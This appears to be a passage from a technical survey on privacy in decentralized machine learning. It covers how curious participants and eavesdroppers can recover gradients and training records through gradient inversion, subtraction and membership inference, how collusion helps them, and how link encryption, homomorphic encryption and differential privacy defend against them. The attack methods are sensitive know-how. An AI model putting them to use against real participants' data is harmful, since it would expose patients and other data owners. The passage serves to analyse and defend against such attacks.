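Some training algorithms average the participants' models several times between gradient steps to keep them close together. This makes the attack easier, because the gradients stay fixed while more messages arrive.

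### Pictures from 28 links away

El Mrini and colleagues tested the training attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They used logistic regression, a single-layer model for which the attacker can calculate a record directly from its gradient, so any errors came from estimating the gradients, not inverting them. The attacker started once the model was close to convergence and the gradients were stable, and used about as many rounds as information needs to cross the network.

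One test modeled its network on the marriages among 15 Florentine families in the 15th century. Most participants, except those at the edge of the network, could reconstruct a large share of the others' pictures. The threshold for success was fairly lenient, allowing a typical pixel error of almost a third of the full brightness range.

In a harder test, 31 participants were connected in a line with the attacker at one end. The attacker recovered informative pictures from participants up to 28 links away. With a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attacker needed a separate gradient inversion method but still recovered accurate pictures from up to 26 links away.

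These results show that distance alone doesn't protect participants, but they depend on favourable conditions. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ in the Florentine test and 10⁻⁶ for the digits, whereas Touat and colleagues trained their models with rates between 0.001 and 0.01. El Mrini and colleagues report that accurate reconstruction becomes impossible when the rate is too high, because the gradients then vary too much. A passive attacker can't set the learning rate, although it can choose which rounds to analyse.

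Each participant also had only one record. A real hospital has thousands, and its gradient is an average over a batch of them. El Mrini and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, since an attacker could pass the recovered gradient to a method designed for batches. But hospitals usually draw a new random batch in each round, so their gradients vary even when the model hardly changes. This variation would probably weaken the attack on distant participants before the inversion step begins.

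The attacker must also know the weight matrix W, which El Mrini and colleagues consider reasonable because collaborations between hospitals, for example, tend to be public. They add that W is difficult to hide from participants because each attacker knows at least its own row, and published statistics such as the spectral gap can reveal further links. The attacker may not always need to know the weights. In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) recover individual updates from summed messages when several participants collude, without being given the weights.

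### What a neighbour can recover at any learning rate

A participant attacking an immediate neighbour doesn't need gradients to change slowly. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) studies a curious participant that initially knows only who its own neighbours are. To recover a neighbour's gradient, this participant needs the model from which the neighbour took its latest step. It can use its own model instead in the first round and near the end of training, when everyone's models are almost the same.

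An attacker that receives messages from all of the victim's neighbours can calculate the victim's starting point. It averages the models that the victim averaged in the previous round and subtracts the result from the victim's new message, which leaves exactly the victim's gradient step. In the row of three hospitals, the middle one can recover the gradient steps of both others in every round, because it is their only neighbour. In the ring of five, participant 1 can't recover participant 2's gradient step this way after the first round, because it doesn't receive participant 3's model.

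The attacker can do this without a map of the network by averaging the previous models of different groups of its own neighbours and checking which average is closest to the victim's new message. The right group's average should differ only slightly from the message, since a single gradient step is small. Pasquini and colleagues used the recovered gradient to reconstruct CIFAR-10 pictures from a batch of 16, with the same quality a server would achieve. If the neighbours change during training, being connected to the victim for two consecutive rounds can be enough.

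In *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning*, Biswas, Even and colleagues (2024) ran a first-round attack on a larger scale. Each of 100 participants trained on 16 ImageNet photographs and tried, without colluding, to reconstruct its neighbours' pictures. The reconstructions were close enough to reveal what the originals showed. The attackers knew the labels and had a pretrained network for improving the reconstructions, an aid that Valadi and colleagues excluded from their more reassuring tests. The target model was LeNet, a small, old design. The experiment therefore confirms that neighbours can get usable gradients in ordinary decentralized training, but provides little evidence about how well large modern models resist inversion.

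Even without a gradient, a neighbour can use membership inference to test whether a particular record was in the victim's training data. Pasquini and colleagues attribute much of this risk to what they call local generalization. Until the models converge, each participant's model reflects its own data more than anyone else's. In a chain of participants, an update from four links away reaches the model at the end with a weight of 1/54, while the next participant's update has a weight of 1/2. Each model therefore fits its owner's records unusually well, which membership inference exploits.

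A participant with several neighbours can sharpen the signal by comparing their models. Let the attacker average over m models, including its own and the victim's. It computes

m · (victim's model − (sum of the other m − 1 models)/m).

An attacker can use what Pasquini and colleagues call functional marginalization to amplify the difference between the victim's model and the others. If four models have a certain parameter at 10 and the victim has it at 10.2, the calculation multiplies the difference of 0.2 by five and adds it to 10, giving 11. This works best when the models are fairly similar, because the difference then comes mostly from the victim's own data. When they are far apart, the average of the others is a poor baseline, and the attacker does better with the original message. Once all the models are identical, the calculation changes nothing.

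### Whether every participant becomes as powerful as a server

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that decentralized learning offers no privacy advantage over federated learning. Participants in decentralized learning receive their neighbours' individual updates, which only the server receives in federated learning. They therefore learn more about each other than they would in federated learning, whatever the shape of the network.

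To test this, Pasquini and colleagues trained an image model, ResNet20, with and without a server. They compared how well membership inference worked at moments when the two systems overfitted equally. When overfitting was close to zero, the federated average revealed almost nothing about membership, but messages from neighbours in decentralized training still revealed some information about it. The difference disappeared as the participants' models converged.

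Adding links to the network makes the models more alike, which reduces the leakage from each one, but it also gives each participant more messages to combine. A curious participant linked to everyone receives every update and can isolate every gradient, as a server can. Pasquini and colleagues assume that participants are free to choose their neighbours, so any number of them could get into this position, whereas in federated learning only the server is in it.

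The comparison with other participants seems sound as long as messages are unprotected. The comparison with a server depends more on the network. If five hospitals agree on a fixed ring, none can add a link to a chosen victim, and each receives updates from only two others. A hospital that mainly distrusts a central operator may reasonably prefer the ring, even though it reveals more to its two neighbours. El Mrini and colleagues' attack weakens the case for sparse networks, but mostly when participants are averaging or training very slowly.

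Touat and colleagues object that some of Pasquini and colleagues' results assume an attacker with a server's powers, or victims with no honest participants nearby. They consider these assumptions unrealistic when neighbours keep changing. *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion from Pasquini and colleagues on information-theoretic grounds.

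### Recent measurements of membership inference

Touat and colleagues found that better mixing can have a large benefit. They simulated 150 participants (60 for one of the four datasets), each with only two neighbours at a time, and compared fixed neighbours with changing ones. The ranges below cover the four datasets, when the models were most accurate. Random guessing would give an attack accuracy of 50% and would find 1% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

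| Neighbours | Accuracy of the trained models | Accuracy of the attack | Members found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 15.8–76.4% | 72.0–98.8% | 2.0–91.8% |
| Changing | 30.4–80.9% | 67.0–94.6% | 2.0–20.3% |

The models were also more accurate with changing neighbours, but the attack still performed well above chance. The results in the last column vary most. On one dataset with fixed neighbours, the attacker could identify nearly all members with few false alarms, while on another it could confidently identify almost none.

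On CIFAR-10, a changing network with ten neighbours per participant did about as well as a fixed one with 25, while sending far fewer models. When participants had different mixes of categories, the attack succeeded more often throughout training, and changing neighbours didn't fully offset this. This matters for hospitals, because their patients usually differ from one hospital to another. Models that overfitted early stayed vulnerable, even if they later performed better on new data.

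Average results can understate the risk to the most exposed people. Touat and colleagues planted mislabelled records, which models tend to memorise, and looked for the most exposed ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack found up to 100% of them. A patient with a very unusual record could be similarly exposed, although mislabelled records are meant as a worst case.

A neighbour could run the same test on the models it receives, though with a less well-tuned threshold. Seeing the whole network only increases the number of possible victims.

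Changing neighbours lowers the success rate of attacks against each model, but lets a curious participant receive models from more people during the run. It can therefore be good by Touat and colleagues' measure and potentially bad by El Mrini and colleagues'. Which effect matters more depends on whether the concern is the average leak or the number of participants who can observe each victim.

More recent results suggest that the shape of the network sometimes makes little difference. Tomassen (2026), in *Topology-Aware Privacy Amplification in Decentralized Learning*, measured membership inference on CIFAR-100 in ring, star, grid, random and fully connected networks. Without any protection, the attack's AUC was about 0.97–0.99 in all of them. The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even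 the good mixing in a fully connected network apparently didn't help much. One likely reason is that each participant had few records, which Tomassen lists as a limitation. A participant's model can memorise a small dataset during local training, and the participant then sends that model before averaging can dilute what it memorised.

### What collusion adds

Members of a coalition can combine their rows in one knowledge matrix, which may separate values that none of them could separate alone. In the network of four hospitals, hospital 0 knew only that hospitals 2 and 3 had a total of 19. If hospital 2 joins hospital 0 in a coalition and contributes its own value of 12, the two can calculate that hospital 3 has 7. Hospital 2 has no link to hospital 3 and doesn't need to intercept anything.

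Collusion also limits what a protocol can hide if it gives every participant the exact total. In *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) prove that colluders can always learn the total for each group of honest participants who would still be connected to each other if the colluders were removed from the network. All messages between two such groups pass through the colluders, so they can simulate one group with invented data that fit the messages they saw. The protocol must still give the correct total, so the colluders can subtract the invented data and their own to obtain the other group's real total.

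In the ring of five, if participants 1 and 3 collude, participant 2 is cut off from the others. An exact protocol necessarily reveals the total of each group that remains connected, and participant 2's total is its own value, so no exact protocol can protect it. Participants 4 and 5 are still linked, so the protocol has to reveal only their sum. Ordinary gossip averaging can leak much more than this minimum. In the row of three, the other two hospitals are still linked without hospital 0, which is at the end, so an exact protocol would have to reveal only their total of 18 to it, but gossip averaging revealed both values.

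The minimum leak shrinks as the group grows. For independent, normally distributed values with the same variance, the total of a group of m participants reveals ½ log₂(m/(m − 1)) bits about each member's value. This is half a bit for a group of two and about 0.08 bits for a group of ten. In training, the coalition gets new totals each time the participants compute the exact average gradient, so the information can accumulate.

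The choice of colluders matters because it affects the size of the remaining groups. Li and colleagues compared ten-participant networks, each with 15 links, that were either spread fairly evenly or concentrated on a few hubs. The colluders were the best-connected participants, since an attacker who knows the network would corrupt those first. Membership inference against a model trained on CIFAR-10 was more successful with larger coalitions and in the networks with hubs. Removing a hub splits such a network into small groups and leaves some participants with no others to mask their contributions.

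## What an eavesdropper recovers, and what encrypting the links changes

In gossip averaging, each participant's first message is its private value, so an eavesdropper who taps every link has everyone's data after one round without calculating anything. When the three hospitals in a row start with 3, 6 and 12, those are the numbers they send first. A curious participant, by contrast, has to work out distant values from its neighbours' messages.

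In training, the private part of each message is the latest gradient step, which the eavesdropper can isolate with a subtraction.

### Subtracting the mixed model

The eavesdropper has read the same messages that a participant averages before its next gradient step. If it knows W, it can compute that average itself and compare it with what the participant sends next:

η g_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij x_j(t+1/2) − x_i(t+3/2).

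Suppose hospitals A, B and C send models of 3, 6 and 12 in one round and 3.5, 7.2 and 9 in the next. The eavesdropper gets all three updates exactly:

| Hospital | Message | Model after averaging | Next message | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 7.2 | +0.2 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 9 | −1 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the gradients are 5, −2 and 10.

The standard algorithm has this weakness because W and the learning rate are public, as Wang and Poor (2022) point out in *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Inherent Privacy Protection*. They add that conventional algorithms need public weights because participants must agree on a matrix in which every row and column sums to one. Hiding only the learning rate would not help much, because the eavesdropper would still have the gradient up to an unknown factor. That factor cancels in the division that Shariati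 and Alambardar Meybodi use to recover records.

The insider in El Mrini and colleagues' training attack had more unknowns than equations, so it had to assume that gradients barely change. The eavesdropper sees one message from every participant in every round, and each message contains only one gradient it doesn't already know. It can therefore solve for the gradients in order, at any learning rate and even when each round uses a new random batch. If participants take several local steps between messages, it recovers the sum of those steps. Reconstructing records from a gradient is still as hard as it is for any other attacker, so large batches and modern architectures may protect the data even when the eavesdropper has the exact gradient.

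### Tapping only some of the links

To isolate one participant's update, the eavesdropper needs that participant's new message and the previous messages from it and its neighbours, all of which pass over the participant's own links. A tap between A and B reveals A's update of −0.5 but not B's, because B's average also includes C's message. A hospital's links probably all run through the same internet connection, so a single tap there could expose every update the hospital makes, however large the network is.

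An eavesdropper may also miss messages. For server-based learning, *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (2025) assumes that the attacker catches each upload with a fixed probability, independently of other rounds. In the ring of five, isolating an update takes four messages. If the eavesdropper independently catches each one 90% of the time, it gets all four about 66% of the time. At 50%, this drops to about 6%. The eavesdropper can still isolate later updates after missing a round, because each subtraction uses only two consecutive rounds.

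The same subtraction also defeats some protocols that mask a participant's starting value with noise and later subtract the noise so that the average comes out right. Suppose hospital A, which starts with 3, adds 6 to its first message and subtracts 6 from its second. It sends 9, averages this with B's 6 to get 8, and then sends 2. The eavesdropper also calculates 8, sees that the second message is 6 lower, and subtracts 6 from the first message to get A's starting value, 3.

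More generally, the eavesdropper keeps a running total s. It starts with the target's first message and then adds the difference between each new message and the average it expected:

s(k+1) = s(k) + m_i(k+1) − Σ_j W_ij m_j(k).

The total always equals the starting value plus all the noise so far, so it converges to the starting value if the noise eventually sums to zero. Ruan, Gao and Wang (2017), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Consensus*, simulated this with five participants and an outsider who knew the weights but tapped only one participant's links. The outsider's estimate converged to the true value under both published correlated-noise protocols they tried. Missing a message does matter here, because the noise left in the total no longer sums to zero, but the error is small if the noise has already faded.

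Chen and colleagues adapt the estimator to push-sum, in which each participant also sends a second number, multiplied by the same random weight as its value. The ratio of the two numbers converges to the average. The eavesdropper divides every message by its weight, keeps a running total for each number and uses the ratio of the totals as its estimate. This method recovers the starting values in plain push-sum and in two earlier protected versions, one with added offsets and one with randomised weights. It fails against Chen and colleagues' own protocol, in which each participant splits its value and never sends one of the parts.

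Their eavesdropper knows the weights from the outset, but in plain push-sum it could read them from the messages even without that knowledge. Everyone's second number starts at 1, so in the first round a participant sends the weight alongside the weighted value. Dividing the weighted value by the weight gives the participant's starting value. Chen and colleagues' protocol prevents this by starting the exchanged second number at 0.

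An eavesdropper could probably also estimate an unknown W in ordinary training. A model has at least thousands of parameters, and the same few weights in W apply to all of them, so a single round gives thousands of equations for a few unknowns, though the gradient steps add some error. Late in training, when the models are nearly identical, the weights are hard to estimate, but the eavesdropper hardly needs them because any average of the models is about the same.

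### What link encryption hides

The usual way to encrypt a link is TLS, the protocol that secures websites. The two computers verify each other's identity with certificates, agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt everything they send. Someone who taps the link gets only ciphertext, so they can no longer do the subtraction.

A curious hospital, however, has the keys to the models its neighbours send it. It decrypts them as the protocol requires and can then run every attack open to a participant. Encryption limits the hospital only if it also taps links between other participants, for which it has no keys.

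Encryption also limits how much an eavesdropper can help curious participants who collude with it. *A Weighted Gradient Tracking Privacy-Preserving Method for Distributed Optimization* (2025) considers the case where all of a participant's neighbours are curious and collude with an eavesdropper who reads every channel. If the links were encrypted, the eavesdropper could give them little except metadata (who sends messages to whom, when, and how much).

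This metadata gives the eavesdropper a map of the network, which often reveals W. An outsider can't do much with W alone, but a curious participant needs it for El Mrini and colleagues' attack. The map also shows who is taking part, which may itself be sensitive, for instance if a run involves only clinics for one disease.

Message size and timing can also depend on the data. The size of a compressed model may vary with its contents, while an uncompressed model is the same size every round. Liu and colleagues describe event-triggered communication, in which participants save bandwidth by sending only when necessary. An eavesdropper could then learn from a participant's silence that its model has hardly changed. Padding messages to a fixed length and sending them on a fixed schedule would hide these variations but lose some of the bandwidth savings.

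### Whether encrypting every message costs too much

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, accept that encryption normally deals with eavesdroppers, but they assume unencrypted channels after the initial set-up because encrypting every message of an iterative algorithm "incurs high communication overhead".

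Encrypting the links seems to add little overhead to model training. TLS 1.3 sends data in records of up to 16 kilobytes and typically adds 22 bytes to each. A model with a million parameters takes up about 4 megabytes, to which TLS adds about 5 kilobytes, or 0.13%. A modern processor core with built-in encryption instructions handles a gigabyte or more per second, so encrypting the model takes a few milliseconds at most. Setting up a connection adds more overhead, but participants can keep it open for many rounds. These estimates are based on the protocol's format and typical processor speeds. A real training run would have other overheads, but they are unlikely to change the conclusion.

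The objection is stronger for small sensors that average single numbers. Adding 22 bytes to an 8-byte value nearly quadruples its size, and the difference may matter for a battery-powered device. Much larger overhead estimates usually refer to homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted values. Wang and Poor, for example, cite slowdowns of 1,000 to 10,000 times for this and similar methods.

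Some recent designs assume secure channels. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol tested with up to a million participants, and assumes that every participant has a certificate and every connection uses a protocol such as TLS. The protocol needs secure channels because participants split their private inputs into shares and send them to different people, and an eavesdropper who read enough shares could reconstruct an input. Even without a central server, the network still needs someone to issue the certificates, and participants have to trust that issuer.

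### Broken channels and radio

Link encryption doesn't help if an attacker reads the models before encryption or after decryption. Malware on a hospital's server can do this, and so can anyone with access to a firewall that decrypts traffic to inspect it. *Dynamical Privacy in Distributed Computing* (2019) similarly distinguishes eavesdroppers who intercept messages from those who monitor participants' internal states. An attacker may also record ciphertext now and hope to break it later. TLS 1.3 normally uses a new temporary key for each connection, so stealing a hospital's long-term key doesn't unlock old recordings. But an attacker who could break the key exchange in the future could decrypt them, and medical records stay sensitive for decades.

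Radio is easier to intercept than a cable because anyone in range receives the signal. Encryption protects both equally well if each pair of participants has its own key. If the whole group shares one key, a curious participant can decrypt everything it overhears, which gives it the eavesdropper's transcript as well as its own secrets. Similarly, on a Wi-Fi network that uses the older WPA2 standard with a shared password, someone who knows the password and records a device joining can decrypt that device's traffic, unless the device also uses something like TLS.

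Over-the-air computation rules out ordinary link encryption. Participants transmit analog signals simultaneously, and the receiver gets their sum because the radio waves add up in transit. The sum of ordinary ciphertexts would be meaningless. *A Joint Power-Privacy Control Framework for Decentralized Learning* (Ziaeddini, Yakimenka and Kliewer, 2026) uses this method for serverless training. Each participant divides its limited transmission power between its model and artificial noise. Giving more power to the noise improves privacy but slows learning. The paper's stated threat is curious neighbours, and its DP guarantee covers each transmission in each round, so the privacy loss adds up over a run.

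An outsider with an antenna receives a different mixture from the one a neighbour receives. *MaxModShift* (2026), which studies an eavesdropper on uploads to a server, models the eavesdropper's channel as separate, with noise variance σ²/h², where h is the channel's strength, so halving the strength quadruples the variance. A distant eavesdropper may recover only a noisy copy of the model, while one just outside a hospital could receive that hospital's signal more clearly than its neighbours do.

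The artificial noise in Ziaeddini and colleagues' design is sent with the model, so an eavesdropper can't remove it by moving closer. But static and other participants' signals may hide much less from a nearby antenna, so a guarantee that relies on them to protect against a neighbour might not hold against an outsider.

### Computing on encrypted values

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted values without decrypting them, so a recipient can use a message without being able to read it. All the serverless schemes that Liu and colleagues compare use a kind that supports only addition.

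The best-known example is the Paillier system. Its public key n is the product of two large primes. To encrypt a number m, the sender picks a random r and computes

E(m) = (n+1)^m · r^n mod n².

Modulo n², the first factor equals 1 + mn, so multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them. With a toy key of n = 15 and the random factor left out, 2 becomes 31 and 3 becomes 46. Their product modulo 225 is 76, or 1 + 5 × 15, which stands for 5. The random factor hides the encrypted numbers from anyone who doesn't know the primes. Raising a ciphertext to the power k multiplies the number inside by k, which is enough to calculate a weighted average.

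Somebody eventually has to decrypt the result, and what a curious participant can learn depends on who holds the key.

In Ruan and colleagues' protocol, each participant has its own key. If hospital A's value is 3 and B's is 6, A encrypts -3 under its own key and sends it to B. B can't read it, but it can add 6 to get the encrypted difference, 3, and multiply that by a secret number, say 0.5. B returns the result, still encrypted. A decrypts 1.5, multiplies it by its own secret number, and moves its value by a fixed fraction of the product. The two then repeat the exchange in the other direction.

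A can't tell whether 1.5 is half of a difference of 3 or a twentieth of a difference of 30. If it knew B's secret number, it could immediately calculate B's value. *Secure and Privacy Preserving Consensus for Second-order Systems Based on Paillier Encryption* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for systems with more complicated dynamics: if the system converges fast enough, a neighbour who knows the link weights can reconstruct the other's states, whatever encryption they use. The secret weight therefore protects B's value from A, while encryption protects A's value from B and both values from outsiders.

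The protection fails if all of a participant's neighbours collude, or if the participant has only one neighbour. Hospital A, whose only neighbour is B, moves from 3 to the average of 7. B knows the size of every step A takes because each one is equal and opposite to its own step in that exchange. B subtracts the total change of 4 from 7 and gets 3. Li and colleagues' result on separated groups implies that no exact protocol could prevent this. But Hospital A can no longer calculate C's value, which it could do in ordinary gossip averaging.

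Ruan and colleagues note that if only the starting values are private, encrypting just the first round is enough to protect them, though outsiders can read the later messages. In training, every round involves a new private gradient, so encrypting the first round alone wouldn't be enough.

*Dynamics Based Privacy Protection for Average Consensus on Directed Graphs* (2018) adds Paillier encryption specifically to keep out people who tap the links. Ordinary link encryption would seem to serve that purpose equally well with much less overhead. *Faithful and Privacy-Preserving Implementation of Average Consensus* (2025) makes more use of the homomorphic property, combining it with secret sharing to compute the weighted sum of a participant's neighbours' values on encrypted data. A participant with only one neighbour could still work out that neighbour's value if it knows the weight.

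If all participants share one key, an outsider still can't read the messages, but any participant who taps a link can. Huo and Liu (2020), in *A Novel Cryptography-Based Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Optimization Paradigm*, try to fix this for a system in which an operator sums encrypted contributions. The operator sends each participant a random term to add before encryption, and these terms have a known total. A participant who intercepts and decrypts another's contribution then sees only a masked number.

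Huo and Liu say this holds except in the extreme case where an eavesdropper taps what all participants receive. But a curious participant who taps both directions of a single link could read the random term on its way to the target and subtract it from the target's reply. Encrypting the term with the shared key wouldn't help, because participants have that key.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) calls a shared key pair a "critical weakness" of earlier server-based schemes. One of its two remedies adds an outer layer of encryption that only the server can remove. Like link encryption, this stops other clients from reading intercepted messages. It offers no protection if the server colludes with a client, a risk that *Operator-Theoretic Framework for Gradient-Free Federated Learning* (2025) identifies in schemes with a single key.

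In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Outlier-Resistant Average Consensus and Shallow Ranked Vote Leader Election* (2023), the participants combine encrypted values that none of them can read, and one trusted party, which holds the key, decrypts the average. That party must not see the individual ciphertexts, because if it is curious and taps the links, it can decrypt everyone's starting value. The participants also depend on it to tell them the result.

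**The participants split the key.** *HE-OFT* (2026) uses a scheme in which decryption requires any t of the N participants. A coalition smaller than t learns nothing from the ciphertexts, while one of size t can decrypt anything it has collected, including individual updates. Setting t = N, as the HE-OFT implementation does, protects against coalitions of up to N − 1 participants, but a single missing participant can then prevent everyone from decrypting the result.

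Most of these methods still take a lot of time and bandwidth for large models. Ruan and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds per exchange of a single number on a desktop computer, and 7.8 on small Raspberry Pi boards. That is manageable for sensors, but exchanging a million parameters one at a time would take almost two hours per link in each round. They also used keys of 256 and 512 bits, which are far too short to be secure, since researchers factored a 512-bit number of this kind in 1999. With a 2,048-bit key, each encrypted number takes up 512 bytes, so a 4-megabyte model would grow to about 512 megabytes unless participants packed several numbers into each ciphertext.

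Newer schemes are faster, but their speeds vary widely. *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) compares four ways of adding up encrypted gradients. For one training iteration of a fully connected network, the slowest took about 45 minutes on the server and an hour on the client, while the other three took 1 to 2.2 seconds on the server. For AlexNet, a larger image model, those three took 31 to 38 seconds.

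Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, reduce the burden on clients by letting them use a light conventional cipher, which the server converts into homomorphic encryption. This multiplies the server's work for each client by about 15,600. In a serverless network, the participants would have to do that work themselves.

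## Independent noise and the price of covering every observer

Local DP protects against eavesdroppers and curious participants with the same noise. Before sending anything, each participant adds enough noise to hide its data without relying on noise from others. Even an eavesdropper who copies every message and colludes with all the other participants sees the target's data only with noise that no one but the target knows. Every other observer sees less, so the guarantee holds against them too, whether or not the links are encrypted.

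### The error under local and central DP

Suppose 100 people each hold a number between 0 and 1 and want to know the average, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Under central DP, a trusted party computes the average and adds noise once. One person can change the average by at most 1/100, so the textbook formula gives a standard error of

√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε) = 4.84/100 ≈ 0.05.

Under local DP, each person has to hide a number that could change by 1, which takes noise with a standard deviation of 4.84. Averaging 100 independent noise terms divides this by √100, so the standard error is 0.48. An estimate with that much error is nearly useless, since always guessing 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. Calibrating the noise more exactly reduces both errors by about a quarter but leaves their ratio unchanged. Reaching an error of 0.05 under local DP would take about 10,000 people.

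In general, as Sabater and colleagues note, the squared error of the average is n times larger under local DP than under central DP. The same gap appears in training, where the noise has to cover all d parameters of the model. For strongly convex problems, in which the loss curves upwards in every direction, the lowest achievable squared error is of order d/(n²ε²) under central DP and d/(nε²) under local DP. Allouah and colleagues describe this factor of n as a limit on what any algorithm can achieve. Papers that give the gap as √n use the standard error instead of the squared error.

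These rates apply to people with one record each. A hospital can average over its own patients first and then add noise to the result. With five hospitals of 1,000 patients each, the standard error in the example would be about 0.002 under local DP and 0.001 under central DP, both good enough for most purposes. But this noise hides only one patient at a time, and hiding a hospital's entire dataset would again take noise of 4.84 per hospital, giving the average of the five an error of about 2.2. The accuracy lost under local DP therefore depends heavily on whether the guarantee protects a patient or a whole participant.

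### Counting the noise that others add

A curious participant usually receives other people's data already mixed with other people's noise. Local DP doesn't count this extra noise because its guarantee must hold even if the observer knows it. Cyffers and Bellet (2020) introduced network DP in *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* to account for this noise. They call the gain privacy amplification, meaning that the same noise gives a stronger guarantee because the observer sees less.

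The simplest protocol passes a running total around a one-way ring. With 100 participants, each adds its number to the total, but only every 99th addition includes noise, with the full standard deviation of 4.84. When the total returns to a participant, the other 99 have added their numbers and exactly one of them has added noise. The participant sees only the noisy sum, so this single noise term protects all 99 numbers. Each lap adds roughly one noise term instead of 100, which makes the error about ten times smaller than under local DP and comparable to what a trusted party could achieve.

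Two colluding participants can break this protocol. If participants 7 and 9 compare the total that 7 sent with the total that 9 received, the difference is participant 8's exact number, unless participant 8 was the one adding noise. An eavesdropper who reads the same two messages can do the same subtraction. The protocol therefore matches central DP against one curious participant but gives most people no protection against an outsider if the links are unencrypted. Cyffers and Bellet suggest having everyone add a little noise instead, with a standard deviation of 0.48 in this example, a tenth of what local DP requires. The subtraction would then give participant 8's number plus that noise.

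The ring protocol of Jalil Piran and colleagues similarly reduces the noise, so that the total grows only logarithmically with the number of participants and rounds. It has the same weakness against someone who subtracts one model from the next.

Cyffers and Bellet also study a version that is more robust to collusion. Each participant adds a contribution with the full local noise to the running total, then sends the total to a randomly chosen participant. The total usually collects many contributions between two visits to the same observer, so the loss is again smaller than under local DP by a factor of order √n. If c participants collude, the guarantee is the same as in a network of n/c participants without collusion. Ten colluders among 2,000 participants would therefore reduce the amplification to that of a network of 200.

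An experiment with this version trained a logistic regression on housing data, with 2,000 participants holding eight records each. The model was nearly as accurate as under central DP at both ε = 10 and ε = 1, whereas training with local DP diverged at ε = 1. The main analysis assumes that participants don't know who sent them the model or where it goes after they pass it on, which is hard to arrange in practice. Without this assumption, the theoretical gain reaches the same order only after about n² steps, which is 4 million for 2,000 participants. The experiment used 20,000 steps.

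### Gossip with noisy values

*Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to gossip averaging. Each participant adds noise to its value once, and the network then averages the noisy values as usual. The paper measures privacy with Rényi DP, a variant of DP with an extra parameter α and losses that are easier to add up. If someone reads participant u's noisy value directly, u's privacy loss is αΔ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the most that the value can change and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is the loss under local DP, or the local loss for short.

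Their theorem gives a separate loss for each pair of participants, which they call pairwise network DP. For a target u and an observer v, with fixed weights W, it is

ε(u→v) = αΔ²/(2σ²) · Σ_(w,t) [(Wᵗ)²_uw / Σ_k (Wᵗ)²_kw].

The outer sum runs over every message that v receives, each from a neighbour w after t rounds of averaging. The numerator is the squared weight of u's value in that message, and the denominator is the sum of the squared weights of everyone's noise. A message reveals little about u if u's value has a small weight in it and it contains many other participants' noise. The values of participants far from v have small weights at first, so those participants should lose less privacy to v.

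However, the formula can understate the loss, because it adds up the messages as if their noise were unrelated. This happens with the three hospitals in a row when the weights are one third and hospital 0 is the observer. Hospital 1 first sends its own noisy value, which contains nothing from hospital 2. It then sends the average of all three noisy values, for which the formula puts hospital 2's loss at (1/3)² / (3 · (1/3)²) = 1/3 of the local loss. But hospital 0 can do the same subtraction as in El Mrini and colleagues' attack, which leaves hospital 2's noisy value, so hospital 2 incurs the full local loss despite its distance from hospital 0.

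Whenever row reduction isolates a distant participant's value, only that participant's own noise still protects it. Cyffers and colleagues report very limited leakage outside a person's own community in Facebook networks, but they calculated it with the pairwise formula. El Mrini and colleagues sometimes reconstructed values from other clusters in such networks. Amplification in a single round of private averaging may therefore be weaker than the formula implies, at least in small or dense networks.

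The bound on the average loss avoids this problem. An observer who receives m messages has m equations, which together reveal at most as much as m noisy values. The average loss over n participants is therefore at most m/n of the local loss, a bound Cyffers and colleagues also derive. With 100 participants, an observer with three neighbours who takes part in five rounds receives 15 messages, so the average loss is at most 15% of the local loss. Keeping the average loss to a given level then takes only 15% of the noise variance needed to keep the local loss to that level. In the earlier example, this would reduce the standard error from 0.48 to 0.19.

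### Why connectivity matters

Amplification is greater when the network needs fewer messages to agree on an average. With an accelerated form of gossip, the number of rounds is of order 1/√λ, where λ is the spectral gap. In each round a participant receives up to d messages, where d is now the largest number of neighbours any participant has. The squared error is then about d/√λ times the squared error under central DP. Cyffers and colleagues work this out for several networks, and for a version in which one random pair of neighbours exchanges values at a time. The table compares the squared errors with those under central DP at a fixed average loss, omitting constants and logarithms. Under local DP, the squared error would be n times that under central DP.

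| Network | All neighbours exchange every round | One random pair at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Expander (few links, but well connected) | same as central DP | same as central DP |
| Two-dimensional grid with joined edges | √n times worse | n times worse |
| Fully connected | n times worse | same as central DP |
| Ring | n times worse | n times worse |

In a fully connected network, every participant receives everyone else's noisy value in the first round, so there is no privacy amplification. Having random pairs exchange values solves this because each participant receives values from only a few others.

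On a ring, information travels so slowly that averaging takes about n rounds even with acceleration. By the end, each participant has received more messages than there are participants, and the bound on the average loss is no better than local DP. The running total also travelled around a ring, but it matched central DP because each participant receives one message per lap, and that message combines everyone's contributions. Gossip on a ring instead sends each participant a long series of partial averages that it can compare.

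### What the average leaves out

The table uses the average loss to set the amount of noise, and that average can be low even when a few people have little protection. This is the core of Sabater and colleagues' objection to pairwise network DP. The objection applies to how authors summarise the results, not to the definition, which gives each pair its own bound. Cyffers and colleagues concede that their average "does not correspond to a proper privacy guarantee". They average over the people whom one observer might target and then take the worst observer, whereas Sabater and colleagues describe this as averaging over attacker positions. The objection still holds, because an observer's direct neighbours are a small part of that average.

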